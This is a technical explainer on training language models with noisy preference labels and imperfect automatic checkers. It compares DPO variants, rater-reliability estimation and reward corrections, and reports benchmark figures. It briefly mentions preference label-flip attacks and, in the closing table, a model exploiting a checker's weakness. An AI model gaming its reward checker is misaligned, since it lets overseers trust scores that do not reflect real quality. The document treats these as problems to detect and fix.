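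If new items are free, labeling them is still better value than relabeling old ones. By the rule for how much information noise removes, a label on a close call with a 25% flip rate carries a quarter of the information of a clean one. Labeling 3,000 items once each is therefore worth about 750 clean labels. Labeling 1,000 items three times each and taking the majority is worth only about 470. But somebody has to find or write each item. If a new item costs more than about half as much as a label, it is cheaper to collect a second label on each item, and a third when the first two disagree.

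Repeated labels are also better for test sets, where each wrong label distorts the measurement, and for models that tend to memorise individual items.

Voting removes only the errors that raters make independently. For example, if raters all wrongly prefer the longer response in the same 10% of pairs and err independently on 17% of the rest, a majority vote of three lowers the flip rate from 25% to 17%, but adding more raters cannot lower it below 10%.

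### Training penalties that allow for random flips

A developer can also change the training penalty so that it expects a share ε of the labels to be wrong. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the response the rater chose. Ordinary DPO uses the penalty −log p. Mitchell proposed *label smoothing* for DPO in 2023, which treats each label as partly pointing the other way:

−(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

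Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed *robust DPO* in 2024. It subtracts the penalty for the opposite label instead of adding it, and then rescales:

[−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε)

If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the average of this expression is exactly the penalty that clean labels would have given. *Unbiased direct preference optimization* (UDPO), which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derived, corrects the probability rather than the penalty. It works out how likely the noisy label is under the model and penalises low values:

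−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The three penalties treat individual labels very differently. The table shows how strongly each one pulls the model towards the labelled response if the developer sets ε to .25. The table follows from the gradients in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and those given by Wang and colleagues.

| Model's probability for the labelled response | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | UDPO |
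|---|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | .05 | −.20 | .55 | .03 |
| .50 | .50 | .25 | 1.00 | .25 |
| .05 | .95 | .70 | 1.45 | .09 |

Label smoothing pushes p back down once it exceeds .75, which stops the model from becoming certain about any single label. It doesn't restore the score gaps that flipped labels shrink. If one response is always better and 25% of labels are flipped, the labels favour it 75% of the time, and a model trained with smoothing learns a probability of only 62.5%. The model still ranks the two responses correctly, but the flips and the smoothing each shrink the gap between their scores.

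Robust DPO does restore the gap. Suppose careful raters would prefer a response 95% of the time, but only 72.5% of the noisy labels favour it. When the model also gives the response a 95% chance of being preferred, each label favouring it pulls with a weight of .55 and each opposing label pulls back with a weight of 1.45. The two pulls balance (.725 × .55 = .275 × 1.45), so the model stays at the correct value. But most preference datasets contain one label per pair, so no opposing label pulls back. The pull towards a label never falls below .50, so a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can lower the penalty indefinitely by becoming more certain.

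With unlimited data, UDPO has the same target probabilities as robust DPO. With limited data, the two differ mainly in the bottom row of the table, where UDPO almost ignores a label that the model strongly contradicts. This helps when the model is right, but it also means that a correct label does little to correct a confident mistake.

No penalty can put back the information that flips removed, so the developer still needs more labels than she would without noise.

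### How well the corrected penalties work

Wang and colleagues flipped extra labels at random in Anthropic's helpfulness data and trained Qwen-3-1.7B with each method. GPT-5 then compared the trained model's responses to 1,000 prompts with the responses the model gave before preference training. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained model's response.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
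|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Label smoothing | 72.8% | 70.1% | 59.3% |
| Robust DPO | 78.8% | 72.9% | 68.1% |
| UDPO | 83.4% | 81.2% | 73.0% |

In a smaller comparison on the first 100 prompts, with 40% of labels flipped, GPT-5's judgments gave UDPO a win rate of 71.0% and DPO 62.0%. Three people who judged the same prompts gave average win rates of 67.6% and 62.6%. With 100 prompts, a difference of 5 to 9 points could be chance, so the larger test is better evidence that UDPO helps.

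Some of UDPO's advantage may come from the set-up. All methods went through the data three times, which gives ordinary DPO more opportunity to memorise wrong labels than a single pass would. UDPO also had a noise parameter, which was tried at three settings for each flip rate, while DPO had no such parameter to tune. On summaries of Reddit posts with 40% flips, another robust method, Dr. DPO, did better than UDPO, reaching 82.9% with Llama-3.2-3B compared with 77.2%.

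The same correction works for reward models. With 40% of labels flipped, an ordinary reward model's pick from 20 responses beat the language model's default response only 43.9% of the time. When the reward model was trained with the corrected penalty, its picks won 58.2% of the time.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Developers rarely know ε precisely. The next table shows the score gaps that robust DPO and UDPO would target under different assumptions, given unlimited data with 10% of labels flipped.

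| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap where the true gap is 1 | Fitted gap where the true gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 1.83 |
| .05 | 0.87 | 2.22 |
| .10 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| .25 | 1.90 | No limit |
| .40 | No limit | No limit |

Setting the rate too low leaves part of the shrinkage in place. If it is too high, the gaps are stretched, and above a certain rate the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows. The model can then no longer distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

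Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating ε does not harm UDPO, but their proof assumes that every pair has one certain right answer. An unlimited gap is correct under that assumption, though wrong for pairs on which careful raters would disagree, such as two jokes of similar quality. The researchers suggest a setting that corresponds to a flip rate of 44%, which treats any preference shared by more than 56% of the labels as certain. That may be acceptable for a model that only has to choose the better response, but its probabilities would be useless as a measure of confidence.

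A high assumed rate also slows training. At the suggested setting, the maximum influence of any label is 0.056, compared with 1 for DPO. A version of UDPO that multiplies the penalty by a constant removes this problem and was less sensitive to the choice of setting.

### Estimating how reliable each label is

UDPO applies one flip rate, ε, to the whole dataset. Two other methods use the same formula but let ε vary. RE-PO estimates each rater's reliability and lets ε differ between raters. Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), from Xu and colleagues, lets ε depend on the features of each pair.

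RE-PO reduces the influence of a label that has a low probability of being correct, and can even reverse its effect. If that probability is lower than the one the model already gives to the label, training on the pair pushes the model toward the answer the label rejected. Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on preferences derived from UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges their answers against reference answers. The win rates below correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

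| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

These data don't identify the raters, so the method treated all labels as if they came from one person. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified raters, RE-PO raised Llama's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral's from 28.8% to 31.8%.

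The gain depends on the reliability that the developer assumes at the start. Mistral reached 35.5% with a starting value of .90, but only 30.9% to 31.4% with .99, .75 or .55. Those lower results still beat ordinary DPO, but by less than half as much.

FA-DPO trains a small second model to predict the probability that each pair's label is flipped, based on the responses' lengths, the predictability of their wording and the gap between their scores. Training alternates between updating this model and the language model. If the predicted probability exceeds one half, the method treats the label as reversed.

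To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues generated a rule that gave each pair a flip probability based on its features, then flipped every pair whose probability was at least 0.8. FA-DPO could use only the length features. With 40% of UltraFeedback's training labels flipped, Pythia-1B ordered 51.9% of test pairs correctly after ordinary DPO and 70.8% after FA-DPO. Label smoothing and robust DPO, which assume a single flip rate for all pairs, reached 53.9% and 47.7%, so they helped little or not at all against these errors.

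FA-DPO's success depends on the errors being so regular. Once a method has found the rule that decides which labels are reversed, it can correct them and lose hardly any information. Real raters' errors are less regular. The labels alone also can't show whether raters were wrong about a group of pairs or a different kind of response really is better there, so the method has to rely on the language model's own judgement early in training. In a test on another dataset with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% when the flip model got a head start based on that judgement, and 77% to 85% when it did not.

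Without added flips, FA-DPO raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, but it hardly changed the quality of the trained model's responses. Its win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

The optimal-transport method of Pan and colleagues discards suspect labels. Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching two sets of things so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Here, it matches labelled responses to the reward model's predictions. The difference is small if the two responses have similar content and the label agrees with the prediction. It is large if a response is labelled "unhelpful" but the model predicts that all similar responses are helpful. The method makes only the matches with the smallest differences, up to a set share of the data, and training ignores the rest. The share that worked best in the experiments was roughly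 1 minus the noise rate.

After flipping training labels in three datasets, Pan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in unflipped test labels the reward models explained.

| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.7% | 39.5% | 64.2% |
| Best competing method | 27.5% | 45.6% | 75.2% |
| Optimal transport, no labels discarded | 25.9% | 41.3% | 71.0% |
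| Optimal transport, suspect labels discarded | 30.8% | 46.1% | 77.2% |

The language models trained with the better reward models improved less than the reward models themselves. Qwen2.5-7B's score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, rose from .727 to .745. The method also had a favourable starting point, because it judged similarity using the internal representations of a reward model already trained on other preference data to tell good responses from bad.

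### Correct labels that look wrong

All of these methods treat labels as suspect when they contradict the model or similar items, but rare, correct labels can do the same. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers follow a general rule, 50 are exceptions, and raters mislabel 10% of each group. A model that has learned only the rule will disagree with 95 wrong labels on ordinary answers and 45 correct labels on exceptions. If the developer discards all 140, the share of wrong labels in the remaining data drops from 10% to 0.6%. But only the 5 wrong labels on exceptions remain, so the model can no longer learn that exceptions exist.

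Giving such labels less weight is a milder remedy, but it also tends to discount correct ones. If the model gives a correct label a probability of .05 and the rater is right 90% of the time, RE-PO's formula gives only a 32% chance that the label is correct. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if it starts from a badly misaligned model.

Raters with minority views face a similar risk. RE-PO found a group of annotators in MultiPref with low estimated reliability, but a low estimate alone doesn't show whether they were careless or had different standards. A careful rater who disagrees with the majority on questions of tone will get a low reliability score, and the method will also give less weight to her labels on questions of fact.

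Before removing or down-weighting suspect labels, a developer can have an expert read a random sample of them. If most are correct, the detection method is flagging the wrong labels. The developer can also check whether the suspect labels come mainly from one group of raters or one topic, and separately measure the trained model's accuracy on rare kinds of items.

Removing the most influential pairs makes more sense when someone may have tampered with the labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing or down-weighting the pairs with the greatest effect on training. Its guarantees include separate terms for the bias from losing correct labels and the damage from the flipped labels that remain.

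### Errors that follow a feature

With more labels from the same raters, a model only learns their systematic errors more precisely, and correcting for random flips can make those errors larger. In the earlier example, raters judged the longer response as if its score were 1.5 higher, so a short response that was better by 1 lost to the long one in 62% of labels. Robust DPO or UDPO with an assumed flip rate of .25 would raise the 62% to about 75%, on the assumption that random flips had weakened a stronger preference. The long response's false lead in score would grow from 0.5 to 1.1.

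Information that doesn't share the error helps, and raters without the bias can supply it even if they are a minority. If 35% of the raters judged this pair without regard to length, a narrow majority of all labels would favour the better, shorter response. Adding raters recruited and trained in the same way as the current ones would not have this effect. A developer can find raters without the bias by testing candidates on pairs where the shorter response is clearly better.

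Better instructions may remove a bias at its source, for instance by asking raters to check each claim before they judge the whole response. A developer can easily test this by giving a random half of the raters the old instructions and the other half the new ones, then comparing the two groups' errors on planted faults.

Expert checks are expensive, so they should focus on the answers most likely to contain errors. In the audit where nearly all the missed faults were in long answers, it would be far better to have an expert check long answers that raters had passed than a random sample. Zhu and Kang's check of 600 database questions shows how much work this can involve. For each question, one person proposed a correction and a second checked it, while a third settled the only two disagreements.

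Developers can keep a bias out of the labels by pairing responses that match on the feature raters favour. For example, raters who prefer longer responses cannot apply that preference when both responses are the same length. Making the longer response the better one in half of all pairs is not enough, because biased raters will still favour it in the other half. But a model trained only on pairs of equal length learns nothing from them about how to treat length, so it may keep a preference it already had. Developers should test the model on pairs of unequal length with trusted labels.

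The developer can also correct for length bias statistically, by adding a term for length to the Bradley-Terry formula during training and leaving it out when scoring responses. Estimating the size of this term takes a few hundred trusted labels on pairs of unequal length. The biased labels are not enough because longer responses may really be better to some extent, and those labels mix that real advantage with the raters' bias.

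### Correcting rewards from automatic checkers

Cai and colleagues developed two corrections for reinforcement learning with an imperfect checker. As before, m and f are the checker's miss and false-alarm rates, and J is its Youden's index. The *backward correction* replaces the reward R, which is 1 or 0, with

(R − f) / J

Suppose a checker rejects 40% of correct answers (m = .4) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (f = .1). The corrected reward is then 1.8 for an accepted answer and −0.2 for a rejected one. Correct answers average .6 × 1.8 − .4 × 0.2 = 1, and wrong ones average .1 × 1.8 − .9 × 0.2 = 0, the same as with a perfect checker. If J = 1 − m − f is small, the corrected rewards become large and erratic. With m = .5 and f = .4, for example, they are 6 and −4.

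The *forward correction* needs only m. It weights accepted answers by m and rejected ones by m − 1, here .4 and −.6. Correct answers then get an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −.5, so training lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises that of correct ones.

To estimate m during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. If the second model overturns 20 of 60 sampled rejections, about 200 of the 600 rejected answers were probably correct, and m is about 200/(200 + 400), or one third. This assumes that the accepted answers are correct and that the second model makes no mistakes.

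GRPO standardises rewards within each group, which can cancel such a correction, because rewards of 1.8 and −0.2 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this step and train on the corrected values. They report that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and that the forward version was more stable at higher noise levels.

Both corrections only shift the reward by a constant and, in the backward case, multiply it by a positive number. If m and f are the same for all answers, these changes cannot affect which answers training favours on average. They can make training steadier, and the backward correction restores the balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

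If some answer keys are wrong, a correction based on average error rates can do little, because the checker rejects every correct answer to those problems. Zhu and Kang tested five changes to the training algorithm with 50% wrong keys: the forward correction, two other methods meant to reduce bias, an adapted clipping rule, and a different way of selecting training samples. All five did about as well as ordinary GRPO on the same data, and scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than GRPO with correct keys.

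Wrong answer keys need to be corrected. To find them, a developer can have a strong model solve each problem several times, then have a person check the problems where the model's most common answer differs from the key. Running the checker again helps only if its errors vary between runs. A language model's errors may vary, but a fixed rule will repeat the same mistake.

### Choosing a remedy

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Check on trusted items |
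|---|---|---|
| Ranking intact, threshold moved | Reset the cut-off on about 100 faulty and 100 sound answers | Accuracy rises, while d′ or the AUC stays the same |
| Random errors, new items cheap | Label more items once each, and use a corrected penalty if the flip rate is roughly known | Accuracy keeps rising with more data, and confidence matches accuracy |
| Random errors, items scarce or meant for testing | Collect two labels per item and a third where they disagree | Experts reverse about as many verdicts as the majority formula predicts |
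| Errors mainly on close calls | Collect more independent votes on those items, or give them less weight | Correct labels on rare and difficult items survive |
| Some raters much less reliable than others | Estimate each rater's reliability, as RE-PO does | Low-scoring raters also do badly on questions of fact |
| Errors that follow a feature | Use different raters, clearer instructions, targeted expert checks or matched pairs | Accuracy is similar whether or not the better response has the feature |
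| Stable differences of values | Decide whose standard applies, or model groups of raters separately | Predictions hold for each group's judgements of new items |
| Checker errs at random | Train longer, or correct the reward without normalising it away | The trusted score rises along with the reward |
| Wrong answer keys | Correct or remove the affected problems | A person who solves a sample of problems agrees with the keys |
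| Model exploits a weakness of the checker | Fix the checker and retrain from a version that predates the exploit | High-reward answers are correct when a person reads them |
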